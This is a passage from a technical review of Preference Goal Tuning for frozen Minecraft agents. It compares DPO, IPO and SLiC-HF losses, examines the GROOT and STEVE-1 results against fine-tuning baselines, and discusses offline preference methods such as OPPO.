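When recordings are long, the loss can become very small before the agent's behaviour at any one step has changed much, because the margin adds up over the steps. If a new vector favours the winner by only 0.05 per step over 128 steps, the margin is already 6.4. With β = 0.6, the pair's influence on the vector has then fallen to about 4 per cent of its initial strength.

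The other safeguard is to stop training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a partial remedy for DPO. Zhao and colleagues' published code holds out some pairs and keeps the vector with the lowest loss on them. Its example command runs the Adam optimizer for 50 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.01. If each pass is a single step, each number in the vector is unlikely to move by much more than 0.5.

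The check on held-out pairs is weaker than it looks because the program forms the pairs before dividing them, so the same trajectory can appear in both the training and held-out pairs. If a winning trajectory succeeded by luck, a vector that reproduces its irrelevant actions will also score well on the held-out pairs that contain it. Dividing the trajectories before pairing them would be a stricter test.

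### IPO and SLiC-HF

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to make the regularization work even when judges always agree. Their objective is the probability that the policy's response beats another one, minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the reward that DPO assigns implicitly has no upper limit and can outweigh the penalty, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains. The practical loss is a squared error:

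L_IPO = E[(h − m)²], with m = 1/(2ρ)

ρ is the regularization strength, which the IPO paper writes as τ, a symbol used here for a trajectory. The loss is lowest when the margin equals m and rises beyond that. If there are two actions, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and the judge always prefers the first, then IPO chooses the first action 62 per cent of the time with ρ = 1 and 99 per cent with ρ = 0.1. DPO would reach 100 per cent in both cases if training continued long enough.

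The alternative from Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, uses a hinge, a loss that falls in a straight line and then stays at zero:

L_SLiC-HF = max(0, δ − log p(y_w) + log p(y_l)) − λ log p(y_ref)

The first part, the hinge, becomes zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ. The second part encourages the model to keep a target response y_ref probable, which holds it near its starting point. The hinge contains no reference policy, so a pair that the model already ranked correctly by a wide enough margin has no influence, whereas DPO and IPO require every pair to improve on the reference.

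The table shows the three losses for the chopping example, using only the first part of the SLiC-HF loss. IPO's target margin is 3.33, which corresponds to β = 0.6 in the comparison after the table.

| g | Chance of chopping | Margin h | DPO loss (β = 0.6) | IPO loss (m = 3.33) | SLiC-HF ranking loss (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 11.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.437 | 5.4 | 0 |
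| 1 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.263 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1.67 | 0.84 | 3.33 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.027 | 7.1 | 0 |

DPO would continue past the last row, IPO would settle at g = 1.67, and SLiC-HF would stop pushing at g = 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues regard the three losses as interchangeable in PGT and support this with approximations. Near h = 0, the DPO loss is close to log 2 − (β/2)h + (β²/8)h². Tang, Guo and colleagues had analysed a family of such losses in this way in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the h term pushes winners and losers apart, and the h² term pulls the policy back towards the reference. This quadratic is an IPO loss with a target margin of 2/β, which is 3.33 for β = 0.6. For very large β, the DPO loss divided by β approaches a hinge.

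The approximation is good only for small margins. The quadratic turns upwards at 2/β and so penalizes larger margins, while the real DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which is the problem that led to IPO. The second part of the SLiC-HF loss equals a KL penalty, up to a constant, if the target responses come from the reference policy. In the original work, they were either human-written summaries or the best of several samples from the model.

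IPO's fixed target also has a drawback. It uses the same margin for every pair, which makes training push harder on pairs that are nearly equal and less hard on pairs with a clear winner, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025). A pair with six logs against none would count no more than a pair with three against two. In PGT this is hardly a disadvantage compared with DPO, because a DPO label does not record the size of the difference either.

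The target may also be too small to reverse the reference's ranking, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. If the reference goal makes a losing recording e¹⁰ times as probable as the winner, a target margin of 3.33 still leaves the loser much more probable. This would matter for a language model choosing between two specific answers. A Minecraft agent will almost never repeat a hundred-step recording exactly, so the kinds of action that winners share matter more than the ranking of any two recordings.

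Zhao and colleagues tried all three losses on six tasks with GROOT. In the training scenarios, DPO did best on four tasks, IPO on one and SLiC-HF on one. The only result worse than the original goal was SLiC-HF's on mining obsidian. If a runaway vector had been a serious problem in these experiments, IPO should have had a more consistent advantage. The comparison doesn't settle which loss is better, because each depends on its settings. Tang and colleagues found that the losses in the family they studied offered similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference when each had suitable settings.

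The SLiC-HF experiments on summaries of Reddit posts support two other choices in PGT: contrasting preferred examples with rejected ones, and learning from the agent's own attempts. Further training on the preferred summaries alone raised the model's win rate against human-written summaries from 45 to 52 per cent, as judged by another model. Contrasting them with the rejected summaries raised it to 83 per cent. The summaries in these pairs came from other models, and as training continued, the loss fell as expected but the trained model's summaries kept getting longer. When Zhao, Joshi and colleagues used pairs sampled from the model itself, training converged reliably. PGT also collects new attempts from the agent in each round.

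### Does the environment ignore the goal?

The derivation removes the game's probabilities by assuming that g affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is safe for Minecraft because the game receives only key presses and mouse movements, not g. The derivation still holds even though the agent sees only part of the world and GROOT takes earlier frames into account, provided that the network processes the same history under both goals. The assumption would fail if another player could read the agent's instruction and responded to it, for instance by bringing the agent an axe.

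Even where the assumption holds, luck still affects the comparisons. An attempt may win because it started next to a tree. Because a single label covers the entire trajectory, the loss then credits every action in that attempt, including the ones that made no difference. It takes many pairs to average out such accidents.

### Does every vector produce sensible behaviour?

Zhao and colleagues also assume that, for every possible g, the agent's behaviour remains among the "valid, physically coherent behaviors" it learned in its original training. They use this assumption to justify searching over g without an explicit limit on how far to go. The assumption is doubtful beyond the narrow sense that the network always outputs legal key presses. GROOT's policy learned from vectors its encoder produced for real videos, and nothing in that training determined what it should do with a vector far from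 them. For example, the chopping policy at g = 10 would keep swinging its axe in an empty field.

The assumption is more plausible near the reference goal, and early stopping keeps the search there. But if each round uses the latest vector as its reference, the loss no longer measures the distance from the encoder's original vector, so small changes over three rounds can add up to a large one.

The researchers call this assumption a "support/safety prior", but coherent behaviour is not necessarily harmless. Minecraft players also burn down houses and attack villagers, and a policy trained on their videos can do so competently.

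### Does any vector match the target?

The derivation assumes that some g reproduces the target distribution exactly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally impossible. The target can raise or lower the probability of each trajectory separately, but g has only 512 numbers and can act only through behaviours the frozen policy has learned. They say PGT then finds a projection, which is the closest match the policy allows.

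What counts as closest depends on the pairs. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds that when no available policy expresses the true reward, DPO's result depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data. DPO can then reverse a preference, or even produce a policy with a lower average reward than the one before training. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward in this way.

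This can happen with the chopping policy. Suppose a judge wants exactly two chops in three steps, because a third would damage the axe, and considers all other outcomes equally bad. At g = 0, the policy chops twice in 37.5 per cent of attempts, once in 37.5 per cent, never in 12.5 per cent and three times in 12.5 per cent. Random pairing therefore compares winning trajectories with ones that have too few chops four times as often as with ones that have too many. With β = 0.6, the loss is lowest at g = 2.16. The policy then chops three times in 72 per cent of attempts and twice in only 25 per cent, so it does what the judge wants less often than at g = 0.

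A better vector was g = 0.69, at which the policy would chop exactly twice in 44 per cent of attempts, the highest rate it can reach. Minimising the loss moved g past this value because changing g can only make chopping more or less common overall, not make the policy stop after two chops.

Zhao and colleagues describe the projection as minimizing the KL divergence from the target distribution to the agent's, "or equivalently" as fitting the preference model. These are equivalent when some goal vector makes the agent's distribution match the target, but not always. In this example, minimizing the divergence would never put g above 0.69.

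A real policy can respond to what it sees and choose from far more behaviours than the one in this example. GROOT could stop after the second log if its videos showed that behaviour and some goal vector produced it. The example still shows why a falling loss does not prove that the agent has improved. The only direct test is to measure J(g), the average score in new attempts. In one of the Minecraft experiments, STEVE-1's success rate at hunting fell from 2.9 to 1.0 per cent after tuning, though the cause is unknown.

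### When every attempt fails

PGT cannot learn if all attempts receive the same score. For example, an agent that never kills the monster it should fight scores zero every time. The published code forms a pair only when one attempt scores higher than the other, so it would produce no pairs. Assigning the labels at random would not help, because winners and losers would come from the same distribution and their effects on the starting vector would cancel on average. Consistent with this, STEVE-1 never succeeded at enchanting an item or at combat in the training scenarios, and both tasks stayed at zero after tuning.

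Rare successes provide a signal, but a fragile one. In 300 attempts, an agent with a 1 per cent success rate has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent with a 0.1 per cent success rate has a 26 per cent chance. GROOT's initial success rate on using flint was 1.2 per cent, which would give about four successes in 360 attempts. A program can pair those four with hundreds of failures, but all the information about what to do comes from the four successful recordings, which also include unrelated events.

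Scoring partial progress can help when every attempt fails. A person, or a program that measures distance, could still prefer an attempt in which the agent approached the monster to one in which it wandered off. These preferences could then move the vector towards goals that make a first success likely. If even the best attempts show no progress, someone has to supply an outside example, as Zhao and colleagues did with 20 human recordings of the trident task.

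## Minecraft experiments with automatically ranked trajectories

In most of the Minecraft experiments with PGT, a program ranked the attempts by total reward, without human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues chose 17 tasks for which the game records a reward and used two frozen policies, GROOT and STEVE-1. They used the DPO loss except when comparing it with other losses. The computation ran on an RTX 4090 gaming graphics card.

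### SkillForge and the choice of tasks

Most of the tasks come from Minecraft SkillForge, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built to test GROOT. It has 30 tasks in six groups: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. Each task specifies a starting situation and a scale that human judges use to rank recordings of attempts. In the wood task, the player starts in a forest with an iron axe. Running away ranks lowest, approaching the trees ranks higher, and chopping one down and collecting the logs ranks highest. In the treasure task, the player starts in front of a villager's house. Ignoring the house ranks lowest, followed by opening the door, going in, opening the chest and, at the top, taking what is inside. Cai and colleagues later extended the benchmark for GROOT-2, but the PGT experiments use the original tasks.

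Zhao and colleagues replaced the judges' scales with the game's reward. For most tasks, they report a success rate, counting an attempt as a success if its reward is above zero. For collecting wood, tunnelling and planting, they report the amount of reward because agents succeed in over 95 per cent of attempts.

They left out tasks that the agents always completed and whose reward gave no further information, such as sleeping in a bed, and tasks too difficult for the agents to ever complete. They also left out tasks for which the game logs no reward, which removed smelting food and the whole building group. They added one task from outside the benchmark, mining obsidian, because it requires the agent to pursue one goal for a long time.

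This selection makes sense for testing an optimizer, which needs room for improvement and some successes to learn from. But the average gain applies only to tasks of this kind, and would be lower if it included tasks that agents already complete every time.

### Training scenarios and unseen scenarios

For each task, the researchers used three training scenarios, in which the agent made the attempts for tuning, and three unseen ones. They call tests in the first kind in-distribution and tests in the second out-of-distribution. The unseen scenarios keep the task but change at least one of four things:

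- the randomly generated map and the starting point
- the biome, for example from plains to forest when the agent has to carve a pumpkin
- the tool, for example from an iron sword to a diamond axe for hunting
- the position of an object, for example a stonecutter that stands in front of the agent instead of being in its hand

Such changes can make a task easier or harder, so scores can usefully be compared between methods within one setting, but not between the two settings. With its original goal, GROOT had a higher wood score in the unseen scenarios than in the training ones (3.88 against 3.14), but its success rate for obsidian was a tenth as high (4.2 against 42.0 per cent).

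"Out-of-distribution" here means outside the distribution of the attempts used for tuning. GROOT's original training on a large collection of human play already included forests, plains and axes. The tests therefore measure whether the tuned vector is too specialized for three scenarios, not whether the agent can cope with a situation unlike any in its original training.

Each success rate comes from 500 or 1,000 test runs. With 500 runs, a rate near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The rates are therefore fairly precise for the three scenarios tested, but these are a small sample of the worlds in which an agent might need to collect wood.

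### What drives the averages

Zhao and colleagues report average relative improvements of 72.0 per cent for GROOT and 81.6 per cent for STEVE-1 in the training scenarios. For the unseen scenarios, they report 73.8 and 36.9 per cent, though their individual results average 74.4 and 38.1 per cent.

A relative improvement is the gain divided by the starting value, so it can be huge when the starting value is small. GROOT's success rate with flint and steel, a tool for lighting fires, rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent, a gain of 6.2 percentage points but a relative improvement of 517 per cent. Its success rate at carving pumpkins rose more, by 9.5 points, but it started at 48.3 per cent, so the relative improvement was only 20 per cent.

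The flint task alone contributes about 30 of the 72 points in GROOT's average improvement. The other 16 tasks improved by 44.2 per cent on average, and the median improvement over all 17 is 34.0 per cent. The agent still succeeded rarely at the flint task, but its improvement there was not due to chance, since it succeeded in 37 of 500 runs (7.4 per cent), compared with the six expected at the original rate.

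STEVE-1's average covers only 15 tasks because it initially scored zero at enchanting and combat, which makes relative improvement on them undefined. Counting these two tasks as unchanged would lower the average from 81.6 to 72.0 per cent. The median of the 15 is 30.1 per cent, so the average also depends on a few very large relative gains. Chance variation in the test runs is unlikely to explain STEVE-1's drop at hunting from 2.9 to 1.0 per cent.

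STEVE-1's average gain more than halved in the unseen scenarios, while GROOT's stayed about the same. This may mean that STEVE-1's tuned vectors transfer less well, but a few tasks with low starting rates could also account for the difference, because such tasks strongly affect these averages.

### Learning by imitation alone

The researchers tuned GROOT's latent goal on four tasks by imitating only the good attempts. This raised the wood score slightly, from 3.14 to 3.28, but lowered tunnelling from 4.91 to 4.76, pumpkin carving from 48.3 to 45.4 per cent and obsidian from 42.0 to 18.2 per cent. Tuning with the DPO loss improved all four results, with wood rising to 3.62, tunnelling to 6.58, pumpkin carving to 57.8 per cent and obsidian to 57.2 per cent.

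When the researchers trained all of GROOT's weights instead of the vector, imitation reduced the success rate for obsidian to 15.0 per cent and DPO raised it to 62.2 per cent. The vector's small size therefore can't be the reason for imitation's poor results. Zhao and colleagues suggest that imitation can't penalize behaviour that is common but unhelpful. Most actions in a successful attempt, such as walking and turning, also occur in failed attempts. Imitation makes all these actions more probable, whereas their contributions largely cancel in the preference loss. This would explain why imitation achieves little, but not why it more than halved the success rate for obsidian.

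Imitation did help on the trident task, where none of the agent's own attempts succeeded. In SkillForge, the player starts this task on a plain in the rain, holding a trident with the Riptide enchantment, which pulls the thrower along. From lowest to highest, judges are supposed to rank running around, breaking a block with the trident, using it to move quickly, and charging it to throw it farther.

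The experiment, from the 2024 version of the PGT paper, used 20 human recordings and no preferences. It doesn't establish whether the ordinary gameplay videos or the encoder caused the agent's failures. A useful control would be to give the agent one of the 20 recordings as its instruction. If it then succeeded as often as with the tuned vector, better videos would have been enough. The agent's few successes after tuning could also have been used as winners in a normal round of PGT.

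### Starting from five different prompts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether PGT does more than repair badly chosen prompts, which a user could do by choosing a better clip. They started from five different prompts and compared the results with the best reference video that a person had selected. After several rounds of tuning, all five led to better results than that video. The researchers also report that prompts that already worked well improved.

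This is good evidence that the best vector differs from the one the encoder produces for a person's chosen clip. How strongly it counts against searching for clips depends on how many the person could choose from. PGT uses hundreds of scored attempts per round, and a program could use the same number to test a large library of clips and keep the highest-scoring one. That search would be a stronger competitor than human judgement, but it could only find vectors that the encoder produces for existing videos, whereas PGT can move to any point in the space.

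### Changing the weights instead

The most important comparison is with methods that change the policy itself. In full fine-tuning, the researchers applied the same preference loss to all 86 million weights instead of the goal's 512 numbers, and trained a separate copy of GROOT for each task. They also tried three economical methods:

- LoRA adds small trainable matrices alongside the network's large ones (393,000 trained numbers).
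- BitFit trains only the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output (80,000).
- VeRA adds fixed random matrices and trains only the vectors that scale them (15,000).

In multi-task training, a single copy of GROOT learned from the attempts at all six tasks at once, again with all its weights trainable.

The first table gives the results in the training scenarios. Wood and tunnelling are amounts of reward, and the other rows are success rates in per cent. The last row is the average relative change from the original goal, calculated from the rows above it.

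| Task | Original goal | PGT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | BitFit | VeRA | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.46 | 3.47 | 3.55 | 3.39 | 3.64 |
| Stonecutter | 31.0 | 44.6 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 66.8 |
| Tunnelling | 4.91 | 6.58 | 6.00 | 6.52 | 5.37 | 5.76 | 5.98 |
| Hunting | 31.2 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Pumpkin | 48.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 50.4 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 61.4 |
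| Obsidian | 42.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 71.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| Average change | – | +29% | +38% | +34% | +27% | +29% | +41% |

The second table gives the results in the unseen scenarios.

| Task | Original goal | PGT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | BitFit | VeRA | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 3.88 | 4.22 | 4.04 | 4.09 | 3.91 | 4.16 | 4.30 |
| Stonecutter | 20.0 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
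| Tunnelling | 3.90 | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.17 | 4.42 | 4.67 | 4.70 |
| Hunting | 20.8 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 27.4 | 31.4 |
| Pumpkin | 16.6 | 25.8 | 22.2 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Obsidian | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Average change | – | +36% | +18% | +38% | +16% | +8% | +43% |

In the training scenarios, full fine-tuning did better than PGT on three tasks, worse on two and equally well on hunting. In the unseen scenarios, PGT did better on all six. Zhao and colleagues report its advantage there as 13.4 per cent. Dividing each PGT result in the second table by the corresponding result for full fine-tuning gives an average advantage of 13.9 per cent. The advantage is largest on obsidian, at 37 per cent, and averages 9 per cent on the other five tasks. By the same calculation, PGT was 4 per cent behind in the training scenarios.

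The individual differences are small. For obsidian, 8.2 against 6.0 per cent means 41 successes against 30 in 500 runs each. That difference could be chance, as could those in the other three success rates. The result is more convincing because all six differences favour PGT, which would happen about once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good.

Full fine-tuning improved on the original goal in all six unseen tests, although Zhao and colleagues write that it "often degrades generalization". Its average gain did shrink, from 38 per cent in the training scenarios to 18 per cent in the unseen ones, while PGT's did not.

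The stonecutter task shows one way this can happen. Full fine-tuning doubled the success rate in the training scenarios, from 31.0 to 62.2 per cent, but hardly changed it in the unseen ones. In training, the agent holds the stonecutter and has to put it down before using it, while in the unseen scenarios it is already in place. If fine-tuning mostly taught the network to put the stonecutter down, the lack of improvement would be because the unseen scenarios have little use for that skill, not because the network memorized the training scenery.

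PGT did better than LoRA, BitFit and VeRA on three tasks in the training scenarios and on four in the unseen ones. But LoRA's average gain was slightly higher than PGT's in both settings, because LoRA did much better on obsidian. Without obsidian, the average gains in the unseen scenarios were 25 per cent for PGT, 18 for VeRA, 15 for LoRA and 10 for BitFit.

Zhao and colleagues argue that PGT resists overfitting because it trains so few numbers. But BitFit, which trains a fifth as many parameters as LoRA and far fewer than full fine-tuning, transferred worse than both, with or without obsidian. This suggests that the number of trained parameters is not decisive. Where the change is made may matter more, since PGT changes the goal vector, an input that the policy has already learned to respond to in many different settings.

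PGT did worst of the four methods on hunting in the unseen scenarios, with 21.6 per cent. Tuning the goal vector with the IPO loss instead of DPO raised this to 32.8 per cent, higher than any method in the table. IPO also raised pumpkin carving from 25.8 to 30.6 per cent but reduced obsidian from 8.2 to 4.8 per cent. For some tasks, then, the choice of loss matters more than whether one tunes the vector or the weights.

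Multi-task training did better than PGT on four tasks in the training scenarios. In the unseen scenarios, it did better on wood, hunting and obsidian, and PGT did better on the stonecutter, tunnelling and pumpkins. The 2024 version says in one place that PGT surpasses multi-task training in unseen scenarios and in another that the results are comparable. The table supports the second statement. Multi-task training had the higher average gain, 43 per cent against 36, but PGT was slightly ahead if obsidian is excluded.

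Multi-task training lets attempts at one task improve performance on another, which PGT's separate vectors cannot do. But it requires attempts at every task before training starts, and it changes a network that other tasks may depend on. With PGT, a user can add a seventh task later without affecting the first six.

All of these alternatives can adapt a policy that has no goal input, but PGT cannot. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) notes this limitation and proposes another method for such policies. The method builds one fixed vector from the scores of attempts and adds it to the network's internal activations during play. The vector can be removed afterwards. Unlike PGT with reward-ranked pairs, this method uses the size of each score and not just the order.

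### Learning tasks one after another

A network that learns several tasks in sequence may lose the earlier ones, because training for a new task changes weights that the old ones rely on. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Zhao and colleagues trained GROOT on obsidian, then pumpkins, then making a crafting table, and finally climbing a hill. They compared PGT with four ways of training the full network. Naive continual learning trains on each task in turn. Experience replay mixes in examples from earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and knowledge distillation trains the network to keep its outputs close to those of an earlier version. They did not test hill climbing in this experiment because people would have had to judge the results.

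| Task | Setting | PGT | Naive | Replay | Weight consolidation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsidian | Training | 57.2 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 66.8 |
| Pumpkin | Training | 57.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| Crafting table | Training | 14.6 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Obsidian | Unseen | 8.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Pumpkin | Unseen | 25.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 23.8 | 20.6 |
| Crafting table | Unseen | 18.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

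PGT was best in all three unseen tests, but worst on obsidian and pumpkins in the training scenarios.

Forgetting explains little of the difference in the table, although PGT cannot forget because it stores a separate vector for each task, which later training does not change. Under naive continual learning, the network's success rate for obsidian in the unseen scenarios was 6.0 per cent immediately after training on that task and 6.8 per cent at the end of the sequence. For pumpkins, it fell from 23.6 to 20.4 per cent.

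PGT's largest advantage was on the crafting table, where the naively trained network reached only 5.2 per cent immediately after training on it. GROOT had achieved 6.0 per cent with its original goal, so the network's low score was due to a failure to improve in the unseen scenarios rather than to forgetting. Experience replay and weight consolidation scored similarly at that stage (5.2 and 5.0 per cent), and distillation reached 7.6 per cent. A longer sequence of tasks, or tasks that conflict more, would test forgetting better.

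Separate vectors are also tiny. At the precision used in the experiments, one vector takes up about two kilobytes, while a full copy of the network takes up roughly 340 megabytes. But keeping a separate LoRA adapter for each task would prevent forgetting just as well, at about 1.6 megabytes per task. Either way, a person or program has to choose the right vector or adapter for each task.

### Combining the tuned goal with a planner

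Many Minecraft tasks consist of several steps, which a planner can separate and pass one at a time to an agent such as GROOT. Zhao and colleagues combined GROOT with JARVIS-1, a planner built on a multimodal language model. The agent started in a forest, facing a random direction with an empty inventory. It had 1,000 steps, or about 50 seconds of play, to obtain one of five wooden items, ranging from a stick to a large chest. The researchers report higher success with the tuned goal than with the original one.

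A script in JARVIS-1 handles the crafting, so GROOT mainly had to collect enough wood in time. A stick takes one log, and a large chest takes five, including the one for the crafting table. The experiment shows that a goal tuned for collecting wood still works when the wood is needed to make something else. It is not evidence that PGT improves planning, or that several tuned vectors work well in succession.

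### Differences between the 2024 and 2026 versions

Zhao and colleagues called the tuned vector a soft prompt in the 2024 version of the paper, and in the 2026 version they present it as a control variable for a frozen policy. The 2024 derivation follows DPO more closely and keeps β in the final loss. In 2024 they also reported that β made little difference to the wood score as long as it was at least 0.2.

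In 2024, the researchers named robotics as a field where PGT might work, and the 2026 version includes experiments on a robot model. The stated amount of training data also changed, from the best 150 and worst 150 of 500 attempts per task to 180 of each. But the results for the six tasks in the first two tables are identical in both versions, so this change probably corrects the description rather than reflecting new experiments.

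### What the game's score can show

A program can label any number of attempts consistently, so reward-ranked pairs allow a clean test of the optimization. For most of the 17 tasks, knowing which attempts scored higher was enough to find a better vector than the encoder's.

Zhao and colleagues describe such rewards as the "hard version" of human preferences, but this holds only for someone who wants exactly what the game rewards. In SkillForge's scale for flint and steel, an agent that starts a fire ranks above one that only hits the tree, and an agent that goes "wild with the fire" ranks highest. Someone who wanted a small campfire would rank the same recordings differently. If the reward increases with every fire, a vector tuned on it would score higher while moving away from what that person wants.

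The experiments could not have detected this, because the same reward was used to label the training pairs and to measure the result. They also don't show how many human comparisons PGT would need, since people answer less consistently than a program. The conclusion of the 2024 version says that PGT uses a small amount of human preference data, but people judged the attempts only in the hill-climbing task. The ICML summary is more accurate because it mentions "human judgments or task rewards".

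The choice of tasks adds to the problem because it excludes building, and people probably care more about how a building looks than about how a log was collected. SkillForge already contains what a test with people would need. Its scale for an archway runs from placing no planks, through one and two pillars, to a finished arch. Judges could use this scale to rank GROOT's attempts for tuning. A second group, without the scale, could then choose which of the attempts GROOT makes after tuning they would rather have in their own world.

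## Experiments on recorded trajectories

PGT collects hundreds of new attempts in every round, which is easy in Minecraft but slow and sometimes dangerous with a real machine. Offline methods avoid this by learning from existing recordings, some of which a person or a program compares. Because the agent doesn't act until training is over, nobody can test a candidate vector along the way, and one with a low loss may still produce poor behaviour.

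Many of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection that includes recordings of simulated bodies whose task is to move forward without falling. Hopper has one leg, Walker has two, and HalfCheetah has a front leg and a back leg. Researchers rescale the simulator's reward so that random actions score 0 and an expert policy scores 100. Each body has several sets of recordings. The "medium" set comes from a policy that scores about a third as high as the expert, the "medium-replay" set comes from the training history of such a policy, and the "medium-expert" set mixes medium and expert recordings in equal parts.

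### OPPO: a vector near the preferred recordings

In OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization), Kang and colleagues train an encoder, a policy and a vector z* together. The encoder turns a recorded trajectory into a vector z of 8 or 16 numbers. The policy π(a | s, z) learns to reproduce the recorded actions from z, much as GROOT's policy does. The vector z* should represent the trajectory the judge would like best, and the trained agent uses it as its goal.

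Comparisons affect z* through a triplet loss, named after the three vectors it contains:

L = E[max(‖z* − z⁺‖ − ‖z* − z⁻‖ + m, 0)]

Here z⁺ is the vector of the preferred recording, z⁻ is the vector of the rejected one, and the margin m is 1. The loss is based on the assumption that judges compare each recording with an imagined ideal and prefer the more similar one.

Suppose each vector had only one number, 3 for the winner and 1 for the loser. If z* is at 1.5, its distances from them are 1.5 and 0.5, so the loss is 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2. The loss reaches zero when z* arrives at 2.5, because the loser is then one unit farther away than the winner, and this pair stops affecting z*. The loss would also be zero at z* = 10, far from both recordings, so other pairs are needed to keep z* in a sensible region.

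PGT's likelihood-ratio loss measures how a new goal changes the probability of the recorded actions, so computing it requires running the policy with that goal. OPPO's triplet loss uses only distances between vectors and doesn't measure what the policy does with z*. OPPO therefore depends on the encoder and the policy having learned to give nearby vectors similar behaviour. OPPO also has no reference goal, and its space isn't fixed, because the encoder learns to place the preferred recordings closer to z* while z* moves towards them.

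### OPPO's scores on simulated locomotion

In the main tests, a program made 50,000 comparisons for each dataset using the true reward. Each body's score in the table is the sum over its three datasets, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show results for a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from the preceding steps and a target for the total reward. One version used a reward model learned from comparisons and the other used the true reward. The bottom row gives the paper's own totals, which differ slightly from the column sums because of rounding.

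| Body | Learned vector z* | Vector of the best recording | z*, encoder ignores preferences | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 283.2 | 228.6 | 251.0 | 241.4 | 275.4 |
| Walker | 261.7 | 227.1 | 255.8 | 271.2 | 269.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 172.8 | 126.4 | 173.1 | 170.4 | 169.4 |
| Total | 717.7 | 581.9 | 679.8 | 683.0 | 714.5 |

The policy scored far better with z* than with the vector of the highest-scoring recording. This doesn't show that the learned behaviour is generally better than anything in the dataset, as Kang and colleagues infer, because both scores measure how the policy performed when given a vector, not how well the original recording scored. Half of the HalfCheetah medium-expert data comes from an expert, so the best recording there probably scored close to 100. Yet the policy scored only 48.3 with that recording's vector, compared with 89.6 with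 z*. The result supports the premise of PGT, that the encoder's vector for a good example need not be the best input for the policy.

OPPO's lead over the learned reward is weaker evidence. The lead is 5 per cent of the total and comes almost entirely from Hopper, while the learned reward did better on Walker. On two of the three Hopper datasets, the baseline's scores had standard deviations of more than 20 points across the three runs, so the lead could be due to chance. OPPO does have the practical advantage of not requiring users to choose a target score, which the Decision Transformer does require.

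The distances in OPPO's vector space are also less informative than the triplet loss assumes. Kang and colleagues encoded a trajectory from an expert policy and report that z* stays close to it. Their measurements support this for HalfCheetah's medium set, where the expert's vector was closer to z* than 99.9 per cent of the recordings were. For Hopper's medium set, it was closer than only 30 per cent of them, although z* produced a good score of 86.3.

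### Searching in a space that ignores preferences

GROOT's encoder learned its space without preferences, and PGT then adjusts only the goal vector. OPPO tested a similar setup in an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method. In it, the comparisons changed z* but not the encoder. The total fell from 200.4 to 184.2 on the three medium-replay datasets and from 717.7 to 679.8 on all nine datasets. The latter is about the same total as with the learned reward.

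The agent thus kept 95 per cent of its score, even though plots of the vectors no longer showed a clear ordering by quality on eight of the nine datasets. This is encouraging for PGT because it suggests that a search can find a useful vector in a space that preferences haven't organized. However, the encoder and the policy were still learning from the recordings during the search, so this wasn't a test of a frozen agent.

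Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did test a frozen one. They first trained a policy on recordings without rewards, in such a way that each vector z stands for a different possible reward. Their encoder places recorded segments in the same space. With both networks frozen, they searched for the z that best explains the comparisons:

L = −E[log σ(cos(z, z⁺) − cos(z, z⁻))]

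This is the Bradley–Terry model with the cosine similarity of two vectors as the score. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability that one trajectory is preferred to another cannot exceed 88 per cent. One-sided preferences therefore can't push the difference in scores towards infinity, as they can in DPO.

The recordings came from agents that had explored without a task, and a program supplied 2,000 comparisons per task. On four Walker tasks, OPPO averaged 248 points out of 1,000, while the search with frozen networks averaged 533. Fine-tuning the networks during the search raised this to 763. On four tasks with a four-legged body, the corresponding averages were 569, 663 and 847. OPPO probably scored lower because its policy learns to reproduce recordings, and few of these showed anything close to the desired behaviour.

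Freezing the networks greatly reduced scores on PointMass, where the agent has to steer a point to one of four corners. The frozen version averaged 69 points and the fine-tuned one 571. Yang and colleagues explain that general pretraining doesn't prepare the networks for any particular task, so the search may end at a vector far from those of the recordings being compared. A frozen policy can therefore limit the method's performance even when the body is very easy to control.

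They avoided D4RL for most of their tests because agents trained offline on some of its datasets can score well even when the reward labels are wrong, a problem called "survival instinct." A high score on D4RL is therefore weaker evidence that an agent has learned what the judge preferred.

### How many comparisons, and from whom?

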